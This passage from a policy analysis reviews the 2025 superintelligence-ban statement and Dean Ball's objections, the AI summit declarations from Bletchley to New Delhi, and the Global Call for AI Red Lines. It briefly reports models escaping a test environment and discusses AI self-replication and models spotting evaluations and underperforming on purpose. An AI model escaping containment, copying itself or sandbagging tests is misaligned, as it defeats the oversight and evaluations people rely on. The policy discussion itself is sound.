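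The strength of this argument depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be without a ban. Ball put the chance that AI takes over the world and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if governments set up nothing like a licensing system. Suppose that a global authority would add five percentage points to the chance of lasting tyranny, and that tyranny would be as bad as an AI takeover. The authority would not be worth having on Ball's figure, because it could reduce the risk of takeover by at most 0.01 percentage points. It would be worth having on Tegmark's figure if it removed a fifteenth of the risk, which is at least six percentage points. Two people could therefore accept Ball's reasoning and still disagree about whether to sign.

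Krishnan endorsed Ball's objection, calling the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz replied that Krishnan does not expect even human-level general AI any time soon, and that if Krishnan is right, the ban would stop very little for years.

### The replies

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that a statement of values doesn't need a plan, because people first have to learn that others care about the same thing, and specific plans can follow. As a precedent, Tegmark said that campaigners demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". In the debate he called the statement's vagueness "not a bug, but a feature", because political will would bring experts together to draft the details.

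Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement, and that he and Tegmark disagree about the nature of intelligence. His answer has some force, because legislators who disagreed over whether childhood ends at 14 or 16 could still measure age, and superintelligence has no comparable measure. Alexander and Tegmark show that a demand can be worth making before anyone has worked out its details. But they don't show that acceptable details can be found, and Ball denies that they can.

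Alexander also asked, without offering a better design, why Ball's imagined authority would be worse than doing nothing. Simeon Campos, founder of the nonprofit SaferAI, challenged the design itself. He pointed out that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power, and argued that developers can prove safety before they build. His first point weakens Ball's argument that a ban would lead to a cartel, at least within one country, but doesn't address what happens if another country refuses to join. His second contradicts Ball's premise about testing. Mowshowitz, though on Campos's side, doubts that developers can prove safety and thinks they can only reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

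In the debate, Tegmark proposed a way around the problem of definition. The law would list harms that society will not accept, such as the overthrow of the US government, and a company would have to persuade independent experts that its system was unlikely to cause them. He compared this to how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. Any company could apply, so nobody would need a monopoly.

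Drug companies, however, make and test their products before they seek approval to sell them. If AI companies did the same, they would build superintelligence before asking permission to release it, whereas the statement would prohibit development. Tegmark's other example, nuclear power, fits the statement better, because a company must calculate the risk of a meltdown before it may start building a reactor. But engineers can make that calculation because they understand how reactors fail. Tegmark himself says nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence, so Ball's question of how anyone would gather the evidence remains unanswered.

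Ball's reply focused on politics. He expected people whose jobs or businesses were at risk to pressure any general AI regulator into blocking useful systems. He said he would not support a law creating a panel like the Supreme Court to vote only on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but the outcome would not worry him. This narrows the dispute, because he fears a regulator's reach more than an official veto.

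Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, was surprised by another part of Ball's case. Ball had said he would have stayed silent if the statement had opposed superintelligence forever, and that the "until proven safe" condition worried him because he could not see how research would proceed. Kokotajlo had assumed the organisers included that condition to win over people like Ball. Ball's preference makes some sense, because a permanent ban requires no proof of safety and therefore no approved group to produce it. But a permanent ban would still need a definition and international enforcement, so Mowshowitz may be right to doubt that Ball would have stayed silent.

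### What each extra word costs

The more detail a statement like this includes, the fewer people will sign it. If each added detail independently put off one in five people who share the basic view, five details would leave 0.8⁵, or about a third, of the potential signatories. The loss would be smaller if the same people objected to several details, but it would still grow with each one.

Other campaigners circulated a different one-sentence statement, also in favour of banning superintelligence, among AI safety researchers. Some researchers agreed with it but refused to sign. One objected to an ambiguous term, and another wanted their own concern included. Some would not support a permanent ban or wanted to know how the ban would end. Others felt that policy lay outside their expertise, or wanted to save the field's political influence until after a catastrophe.

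The campaigners replied that nearly everyone prefers their own wording, and that each change means going back to everyone who has already signed. They wanted a sentence short enough for the public to remember, and told signatories to publish their reservations separately. They answered those who wanted to wait for a catastrophe with a version of the groundwork argument, that people respond badly to a crisis unless they already know what experts think. A commenter suggested asking the most important researchers what they would sign before writing anything. Someone who had helped circulate the Future of Life Institute's statement privately believed that its organisers had secured some major names first.

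Short wording can also be ambiguous. One campaigner recalled a policymaker pointing out that the 2023 extinction statement did not make clear whether experts wanted international cooperation. A reader could take it as a request for research funding. The 2025 statement removes that ambiguity by calling for a prohibition, and its conditions for ending the prohibition reassure people who would reject a permanent one. Ball directed his main criticism at those conditions.

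### From the statement to the bills of 2026

If Alexander was right, plans should have followed the statement, and at least one did. Researchers later used the statement as the starting point for a report on how a prohibition could work in practice. The statement's influence on legislation is harder to find. One member of Congress, Don Beyer of Virginia, signed it. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (March 2026) does not clearly show its influence, because people can oppose data centres without having any view on superintelligence.

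More relevant bills came after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment. Within days, a House Democrat and a House Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most advanced models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to act in an emergency, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office (*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

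In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. MeriTalk reports that Sanders introduced the bill on 3 September, but his office's announcement that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes it as forthcoming.

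The bill resembles the statement's demand, but there is little evidence that the statement led to the bill. Neither the announcement nor the bill's summary mentions the statement or its two conditions for lifting the prohibition. Sanders's office justifies the bill by citing the summer's incidents and AI companies' own promises to stop if their safeguards fell behind. In the 2025 debate, Tegmark named Sanders and Bannon as people who feared that superintelligence would make workers obsolete. So Sanders had a relevant concern long before the incidents, though it may not have come from the statement. The incidents are more likely than the statement to have put a ban on the agenda.

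The bill partly confirms Ball's predictions. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, defines superintelligence to include systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This is a much lower bar than the statement's, and it would cover the benign system that Ball described. On a strict reading, it might cover models already on sale. But according to the summary, a national agency would enforce the ban, and negotiated agreements would cover other countries. The summary mentions no group that would be allowed to build superintelligence, so it does not include the global monopoly that worried Ball.

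Ball, who had by then joined OpenAI, signed an open letter from employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026, described in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. In its response, OpenAI accepted that the world would eventually need to "pace the rate of AI advancement" and offered to help develop the tools. Ball could want the means to slow down and still reject a prohibition, so he had not necessarily changed his mind. Yet Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reports that a senior Trump administration official and an adviser attacked his views on regulation that month. If they objected even to Ball's position, milder wording would probably not have persuaded them to support the statement either.

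## The AI summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments, unlike most people who sign open letters, can carry out what they ask for. They have adopted declarations on AI at four summits: Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. They acknowledged a possible catastrophe at Bletchley, described it more precisely in Seoul, and left it out of the Paris and New Delhi declarations.

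### What governments signed

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) also mentions problems of control, in which a system might not do what people want. This warning was only slightly softer than that of the researchers and executives who had written of extinction five months earlier. The governments were much vaguer about the remedy, resolving to study the risks together and support a network of researchers while each country wrote its own policies. The declaration opens with AI's promise for wellbeing, peace and prosperity and returns several times to developing countries, so opportunity was a theme from the start, though it received more emphasis later.

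The Seoul summit produced two main texts, both in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a mild declaration that treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals and describes no particular danger. On 22 May ministers from 27 countries and the EU were more specific, recognising that severe risks could come from a model that helps non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, or from one that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

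*France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists no thresholds among the measures from Paris. The signatories agreed on a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest, a network of observatories to study jobs, and more attention to AI's effect on the environment. In the copy of the statement released by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), they praise Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on safety, but promise to keep addressing only one kind of risk, to the integrity of information. CSIS wrote that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. The statement still used the word, but it no longer mentioned extreme risk.

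The New Delhi declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "harm". The nearest passage states that understanding AI's "potential security aspects" remains important. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration.

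| Text | Extreme risk | Opportunity and development | Aim with a date | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Catastrophic harm, problems of control | Opening theme, beside risk | Meet again in 2024 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | Not described | Equal to safety | Meet again in France | 10 countries and the EU, including the US but not China |
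| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Weapons, evading oversight, self-copying | Two of three main parts | Threshold proposals before the Paris summit | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China |
| Paris, 2025 | Absent | Main subject | Only a list of coming meetings | About 60 countries and regional blocs, including China but not the US or Britain |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Absent | Nearly the whole text | None | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, Britain and China |

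### Unanimity, hosts and Washington

Critics often treat the need for unanimity, the host's priorities and the new government in Washington as a single explanation for the change. Comparing the texts and their dates can separate the three, at least in part.

Unanimity is the weakest explanation for the softer texts. Underdal's law applies when one reluctant government can stop a decision, and no government had that power at these summits. When the US and Britain refused to sign in Paris, about 60 others went ahead. A host does want a long list of signatures, which gives reluctant governments some bargaining power, and the texts did grow weaker as the list grew from 29 names at Bletchley to 92 in New Delhi. But in Seoul the larger group signed the stronger text. And 26 of the 28 Bletchley countries, all except Nigeria and Türkiye, later endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Those 26 had already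 accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, so if it is missing from the New Delhi text, either newcomers objected to it, some of the 26 had changed their minds, or nobody proposed it.

An earlier draft suggests that nobody proposed stronger language, at least late in the process. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), from 10 February, lacks the list of countries but otherwise differs from the final New Delhi text only in spelling, punctuation and grammar. The final declaration came out late on a Saturday instead of the expected Friday (Fortune, 2026), but the delay hardly changed the wording. However, the Council's copy was already a revised version, and governments may have negotiated stronger language out of an earlier one.

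The host's priorities fit the timing of the change better than Trump's presidency does. In May 2024 the leaders in Seoul were already looking forward to an "AI Action Summit" in France, so the word "safety" was gone from the title eight months before Trump took office. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity, and France announced more than €109 billion in investment at the summit. Britain had capped attendance at 100 people, France had more than 1,000 participants, and India opened its summit to 300,000. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) calls the Indian summit more of a trade show than a policy conference.

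The new US government also tried to shape the Paris text. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes a leaked version with only a cursory reference to Bletchley's aims. It cites a report in The Times that the US had insisted on no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The French did not comply with the last two demands. They kept "sustainable" in the title, and the statement mentions AI's energy use and a forum run by UNESCO, a UN agency. They may still have left out existential risk to satisfy Washington, since they lost nothing by doing so. They would have had to decide quickly, because EU governments began voting on 5 February, 16 days after Trump's inauguration, on whether to endorse the statement, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

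The host's priorities therefore explain Paris better. New Delhi is harder to explain, because India and the US wanted similar things. India wanted developing countries to have wider access to AI, and the US wanted to sell it to them. The declaration mentions neither existential risk nor the UN, and it treats AI's demand for energy mainly as a matter of efficiency. That closely matches what the US reportedly asked for in Paris, but India might have written it without being asked.

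A host that wanted a grave warning got one from governments as far apart as the US and China, which gives advocates some encouragement, but the next host can drop the warning. Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva in 2027. If the Swiss propose wording on catastrophic risk, the American response will show how far the US now limits what a host can achieve.

### Why the US and Britain refused the Paris text

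American officials declined to explain why they refused to sign the statement, according to the Law Gazette. Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (*JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*), but the statement contained little about safety. CSIS reports that the Americans disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

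Kratsios set out the American position more fully in New Delhi a year later. He argued that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also compared AI to nuclear power, whose promise he thinks the world abandoned for decades. He welcomed the renaming of the summits, from safety to action to impact, but doubted that it was much more than cosmetic.

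Britain gave almost the opposite reason. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with harder questions about national security. Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated this nearly word for word to a member of the House of Lords five months later. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests that the refusal could be a defence of Bletchley's legacy. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Others suspected that Britain was following Washington, but a British spokesman denied this, saying "This is not about the U.S." (Newsday, 2025).

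Britain said it refused the Paris declaration because the text was too thin. By that standard it should also have refused the 2026 New Delhi declaration, which never uses the word "governance" and has only one vague passage on security, but Britain endorsed it. Both times Britain made the same choice as the US, as one would expect if it was following Washington. Two cases are weak evidence, though, and Britain did sign a separate Paris agreement on sustainability, a subject the Americans disliked.

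The US could endorse the New Delhi text because it required nothing of anyone. Brookings points to the text's "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks and suggests that Washington may accept cooperation of that kind. The preamble also promises respect for national sovereignty, the main theme of Kratsios's speech. The US had a commercial reason to please India as well. Kratsios had come to promote exports of American chips and models, with new finance for developing countries, and refusing to endorse the declaration would have fit poorly with that aim.

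### Critics on both sides

Safety advocates at the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the Paris statement, and Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". Tegmark, in a comment published in the Deccan Herald, called ambiguous pledges "a step backwards" for international and technical collaboration. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for the summits to end so that governments could focus on existing commitments elsewhere.

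Critics who thought Bletchley had focused too much on extreme risk were happier with the Paris summit, but they disagreed about what should replace that focus. In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the philosopher John Tasioulas welcomed the turn away from existential threats because the Paris text dealt with human rights, inclusivity and the future of work. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance for rejecting precautionary regulation altogether. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, likewise wanted governments to stop treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

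The business lobby got much more of what it wanted from the New Delhi declaration than Tasioulas did. The Bletchley signatories had agreed on the need to address human rights, fairness, bias and privacy, and none of those words appears in the New Delhi declaration. This counts against the claim that talk of extinction displaces attention to present harms. If it did, present harms should have received more attention once the declarations dropped extreme risk. They did receive some more in Paris, but a year later the New Delhi declaration largely dropped them too.

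### The institutes and the safety report

Defenders can concede all of this and still claim that the summits worked, because they helped produce institutions that matter more than the declarations. Britain and the US set up government institutes to test advanced models around the time of Bletchley. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU said they aimed to build an international network for the science of AI safety. Both institutes survived the later change in political mood, though under new names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Brookings, the American center still convenes an international network of safety institutes under Trump. China also announced a body in response to calls for a Chinese safety institute, though CSIS notes that it works differently.

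This is good evidence for the groundwork argument, because an institution survived a change of government and the summit wording did not. It is less certain how much of this Bletchley caused. Biden's AI order shows that his officials were already working on the subject. The cooperation on testing also began in a smaller group. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, not including China, and the EU, as well as ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The same ten countries and the EU later signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. Those governments could have worked together without the wider declaration, although the summit brought them into the same room as the companies.

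The International AI Safety Report, which is separate from the UN's later scientific panel, is the other lasting product. Bengio's team had an interim version ready for Seoul and published the first full edition, with more than a hundred contributors, a week before the Paris summit. Britain released the 2026 edition ahead of the New Delhi summit, where Bengio presented it. Brookings describes it as a review of the science on what general-purpose AI can do and its emerging risks, including risks from agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The report discusses capability thresholds that would mark a model as dangerous and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer says in advance what it will do if a model reaches one. It acknowledges uncertainty, immature tests and gaps in the evidence.

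The experts discussed dangerous capabilities while governments left the word "risk" out of their declaration. The experts were independent and did not need 92 signatures, which probably made it easier for them to address those dangers.

Governments have said less about using the report. In Seoul, the leaders affirmed that they intended to draw on it and similar assessments "to guide and align" their policies. All ten of their countries and the EU endorsed the New Delhi declaration less than two years later, but it does not mention the report. Officials may consult the report without citing it in a communiqué, but anyone who claims that it changed policy needs to point to a decision that relied on it, not just a promise to consult it.

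### The companies' promises in Seoul

AI companies made their own promises in Seoul, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish frameworks before the Paris summit explaining how they would assess and limit severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. CSIS reports that many had complied by the Paris summit. However, none presented its framework there, and the companies used the stage to show new products.

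A voluntary promise with a deadline therefore did produce frameworks, though apparently not from every company, and each company chose its own limits. Anthropic and OpenAI had published similar frameworks in 2023, so the promise probably changed little for them. For a company that had none, the deadline is a plausible reason for writing one.

The promise to hold back a dangerous model would be much harder to keep than the promise to publish a framework, and it applies only when a model crosses a limit. Many companies had published frameworks by February 2025, but that isn't evidence that they would hold back a model. Outsiders can, however, compare a company's written limits with what it later releases.

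## The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The companies that made promises in Seoul each chose their own limits on risk, and nothing stopped them from setting those limits too high. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a four-paragraph text published on 22 September 2025, instead urges governments to agree on common limits by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". These red lines would prohibit uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. As with the pause letter, anyone can check whether those it addressed did what it asked.

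### The signatories

Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the call at a meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, organised it with a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. According to the campaign's launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 200 individuals and 70 organisations had signed. By the end of July 2026, the campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, listed over 300 individuals and over 90 organisations. The politicians it features most prominently are former leaders, who cannot commit a government.

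Some senior people at AI companies signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Chinese company Z.ai signed as an organisation. But Altman and Amodei, who had signed the extinction statement, had not endorsed the call when Datamation published *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis*. According to the article, the call is for binding rules, whereas large AI companies tend to prefer voluntary commitments.

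### What exists as the deadline arrives

The organisers published a timetable with the call. Governments could endorse the first red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and a UN dialogue in Geneva could record a fuller set in July. By the end of the year, the General Assembly could invite negotiations, or a group of willing states could launch them. Even on this schedule, treaty talks would only have been starting at the end of 2026, the call's deadline for a working agreement.

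The plan failed at the first step, since the New Delhi declaration does not contain the word "risk". In late November 2026 governments had still not agreed on red lines. On 23 November Guterres asked them to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That year would end almost eleven months after the call's deadline.

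Some officials have taken up parts of the idea. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked governments to agree on red lines and establish independent verification of AI safety, as Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports. Two weeks later the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", endorsed by 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa. They want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

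The leaders' call is the closest thing to what the campaign wanted. But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it is not binding, specifies no thresholds, and was not signed by the US, China, Britain or France. The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, personally favours a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), he left the form of oversight open so that doubts about the UN would not derail the initiative, and the organisers chose not to ask for a pause.

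It is hard to tell how much the red lines campaign contributed. The leaders' ideas about testing and thresholds resemble the campaign's, but the campaign had taken thresholds from the Seoul commitments. The leaders cited warnings from scientists, which might include the call, but they also cited the attack on Hugging Face.

Trump responded the next day, telling the General Assembly that the US "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

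### Possible lines, none of them chosen

The campaign's website gives ten examples of red lines. Six concern what people do with AI, such as letting it decide on a nuclear launch, using it for mass surveillance, or deploying weapons that kill without meaningful human control. The other four concern what AI systems can do: systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction, uncontrolled agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, systems that copy or improve themselves without permission, and systems that nobody can immediately shut down. The organisers endorse none of the ten and say that scientists and diplomats must work out the definitions together.

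The organisers probably also wanted to keep signatories. Commenting on CeSIA's post *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on the forum LessWrong, a reader was disappointed that the text did not mention extinction. An organiser answered that the word would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. The text instead warns of losing "meaningful human control", which the organisers consider a precursor to most of the worst outcomes and easier for policymakers to grasp. A firm position on autonomous weapons or surveillance would presumably have put off signatories too.

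Even so, the coalition took a long time to build. The same organiser recalled that some of the team had expected to finish within ten days of the Paris summit, but the launch came more than seven months after it. This is slight evidence for the displacement charge, because a four-paragraph text occupied skilled people for months, though it does not show what they would otherwise have done.

The organisers call red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree" to argue that an agreement is feasible, but the idea is close to Underdal's law, which critics use to explain why such agreements achieve little. The US and China agreed in 2024 that people should control nuclear weapons, so a red line on this would be fairly easy to adopt and would change little. A ban on self-replicating systems might change what companies build, but the only supporters the website cites for it are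 prominent Chinese and American scientists, not governments.

Since the launch, the campaign has held six workshops in five countries. The campaign says on its website that the same six kinds of risk came up "independently" each time, including loss of control, cyberattacks and harm to children. But all six appear in some form in the call or its first list of examples, so participants who had read them had already seen versions of these risks. People can also agree that loss of control is unacceptable without agreeing on a rule against it.

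### What a ban on self-replication would need

The proposed red line would prohibit building or releasing AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without explicit human authorisation. To be enforceable, it would need a definition of these capabilities, a test for them, a threshold, an inspector and a penalty.

One LessWrong reader pointed out that the wording could cover evolutionary algorithms, long-established programs that solve problems by copying and varying candidate solutions. Another replied that copying inside a contained program is nothing like a model spreading across the internet. The organisers surely mean models that spread, but a treaty would need to make that explicit. It might refer to a model that copies its own weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to a computer its operator does not control and starts running there. It would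 also need to specify who can authorise replication, because the current wording would let a company authorise its own model to replicate.

The part about self-improvement is harder to define. One reader wondered why superintelligence was not on the list and learned that this red line was meant to stop its precursors. The reader then pointed out that AI companies already use AI to write code and evaluate models. If the rule covered only fully autonomous improvement, a company could comply by having an employee approve whatever the AI proposed.

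A rule about what a system is "capable of" needs a test, since a model may have an ability that it has never used. One comment in the LessWrong discussion cited the paper *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, but said it showed replication only in principle and that current systems could not yet replicate at full scale on the internet. Whether developers have already crossed the line therefore depends on how demanding the test is. Evaluators would have to specify how much help the model gets and how well defended the other computers are, and consider whether the model might recognise the test and deliberately underperform.

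The threshold depends on how many trials evaluators can run. A model that can copy itself in 1% of attempts would still fail all 300 attempts in a test about one time in twenty, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If a company ran 10,000 copies of that model and each made one attempt, about 100 would succeed. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence would take about 3,000 trials without a success. No number of trials can establish that the rate is zero, so governments would have to decide what rate to accept. A sensible limit would depend on how widely a company planned to use the model.

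The website suggests an inspection body modelled on the nuclear agency. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, doubt that this can work. Nuclear weapons need components that are rare, costly or hard to move, which makes them easier to monitor. AI inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, which McBride and Thierer expect companies and governments to refuse. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, adds that controls on hardware can fail too, since China's SMIC was making advanced chips for Huawei within a year of the US tightening its export controls. A replication test would be less intrusive than a full inspection, because inspectors could supervise it on the company's own computers. But they would still have to be sure the company had shown them its most capable model.

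The campaign leaves penalties to national governments, which would license advanced systems and punish violations. This enforcement would reach only companies in countries that join the treaty. If the US did not join, other governments could penalize an American company mainly by barring its products from their markets. The treaty would also need a way to respond to a member government that protected its own companies.

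A rule with all five parts might forbid a company from releasing a model if it launches working copies of itself on outside computers in more than one in 1,000 trials run by treaty inspectors. A company that broke the rule would lose its licence. Governments could argue over every term of such a rule.

### Leicht's case against the campaign

In January 2026 Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, used the call as an example of a mistaken strategy. Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and writes for people who worry about advanced AI. By middle powers he means countries such as Canada, Britain and the EU members, which have some international influence but do not lead AI development. He argues that safety advocates there spend their efforts trying to change how American and Chinese companies build AI, which they have no means of doing.

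He writes that the UN has no real power over an issue when a major power objects, and that most of the powerful decision-makers on AI have probably never heard of the call. He thinks national laws that apply abroad do little better. The EU has repeatedly delayed enforcement of its AI Act, and he expects American companies to enlist the US government against any part that becomes burdensome. He concedes that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice is effective, but doubts that it adds enough to the Californian law SB 53 to justify the effort.

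Leicht expects outside pressure to become even less effective. He thinks it works best when mid-level officials settle the details while few people are watching, as he believes happened with the EU's data protection law. AI is now a major political subject, and the US government watches closely for foreign attempts to regulate its technology companies. He does not expect a Democratic administration to welcome such attempts either.

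He also thinks the strategy does harm. American safety advocates often have to deny that they want to import European rules. He argues that by announcing that they meant to constrain the US from outside, advocates provoked a more forceful rejection of international governance than quieter work would have.

Advocates in middle powers ask governments to use their scarce leverage over Washington to benefit the whole world. Some have also been reluctant to support European data centres and frontier models because they fear adding another competitor to the AI race. Leicht says this damages their credibility on subjects where they could help, such as national AI strategy. Some organisations that have changed their approach now work quietly and avoid association with the rest of the movement.

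He thinks advocates should help middle powers protect themselves. This could include strengthening defences against criminals and terrorists who use AI, and preparing for American companies to take over local people's work and earn profits that a middle power could not tax as the US could. He argues that the movement has too few people and too little money to add this to its existing work, and that its reputation for putting the world before the nation would make the new work harder.

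His alternative has since become more ambitious. In February, Leicht and Ball (2026) argued in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. By June, Leicht wanted a group of democracies to build their own frontier models. Tom Reed, introducing an interview with him, put the cost at about $500 billion over four years.

### What he documents and what he predicts

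Leicht's argument about the UN is well founded. The US can veto any binding decision of the Security Council, and it could ignore a General Assembly resolution on AI. The UN therefore cannot compel the US, but the US could still consent to a red line, as it did with China over nuclear weapons.

He presents it as his impression that few powerful people had heard of the call. The organisers counted 300 media mentions, and Bengio described the call to the Security Council in the week it appeared. American diplomats therefore had a chance to hear about it, though they do not decide American AI policy.

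The claim about an American backlash is the most important and the least well supported. Opponents plausibly use the word "European" against American advocates, much as Krishnan used the phrase "Stop AI", but Leicht does not describe any official who became more hostile to international rules because of the advocacy. The red lines call cannot have started the hostility, because Trump had revoked Biden's order and Vance had dismissed AI safety in Paris months earlier. Earlier campaigns, or the EU's AI Act, may have contributed. Trump's speech in September 2026 is consistent with Leicht's account, but it is equally consistent with Trump rejecting any global scheme, whether or not anyone had campaigned for one. Better evidence would be an official who had been open to a treaty and turned against it because of the campaign.

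Leicht presents part of the backlash as a forecast. He discusses a plan by the safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, under which middle powers would threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure to make the US comply. He calls it an honest account of what compelling the US would take. He thinks Americans would find the plan offensive if it became prominent, but says this perception of the movement "hasn't yet spread".

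Leicht also predicted that middle-power governments would be sceptical of advice to spend their resources on a global mission. Eight months later, 22 leaders, most of them from middle powers, endorsed the Call for Control. That suggests safety advocacy has not made them unwilling to take up the subject. But signing required almost no sacrifice, and Leicht was writing about real ones. A better test would be whether any of these governments funds an inspectorate or keeps an untested American model off its market.

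### The replies

Some advocates told Leicht that the red lines would give governments something to rely on once AI became politically urgent. He answered that no US government would let other countries dictate its AI policy, however urgent the issue. That is a good reply to anyone who hopes to bind an unwilling US government, but a weaker one to anyone who expects a frightened US government to look for an existing text. However, the call would give such a government a list of topics without definitions. AI became urgent for many governments in the summer of 2026, but the leaders who signed the September statement still asked for thresholds without proposing any.

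Another reply is that middle powers now have more reason to cooperate. Writing on the Effective Altruism Forum a month after Leicht, though not in response to him, Covi Franklin (2026) argued that Europe's rift with Trump gives middle powers more room to deal with China, which used to see them as part of the American camp. Franklin suggested that if they agreed on safety measures with China, a US administration after 2028 might join to repair damaged relationships. Franklin admits that the argument relies on "a heavy dose of hope", and China's absence from the September statement counts against it.

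The practical reasons for cooperation partly support Leicht's programme. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) recommends that middle powers share information about threats and support joint response teams. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that dependence on American or Chinese AI would expose middle powers' political and economic systems to decisions made elsewhere. A government persuaded by either might invest in its own defences and computing power without seeing a need for red lines.

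The campaign's website also cites the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons as proof that middle powers can make binding law without the largest military powers. Middle powers can do this, but the nuclear treaty did not disarm the countries that stayed out of it. Similarly, a ban on self-replicating AI without the US and China would not cover the companies most likely to build it.

Anthonio Oladimeji, who works on AI policy in Nigeria, accepted much of Leicht's argument when another forum member raised it. Nigerian officials tend to find existential risk abstract and Western, but they respond immediately to the fear that foreign companies will take the value of Nigerian work and data. Oladimeji disagrees that advocates must choose between national interests and global safety, because an official who understands how AI can fail can better protect Nigerians and contribute more to international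 negotiations. Oladimeji also thinks Leicht overlooks countries that have almost no part in AI governance. These countries first need a way to take part, and a UN forum is one of the few places where they have a seat. That is a reason to value the forum even if it never constrains the US, but not to expect it to produce red lines.

### How a badly drafted treaty could do harm

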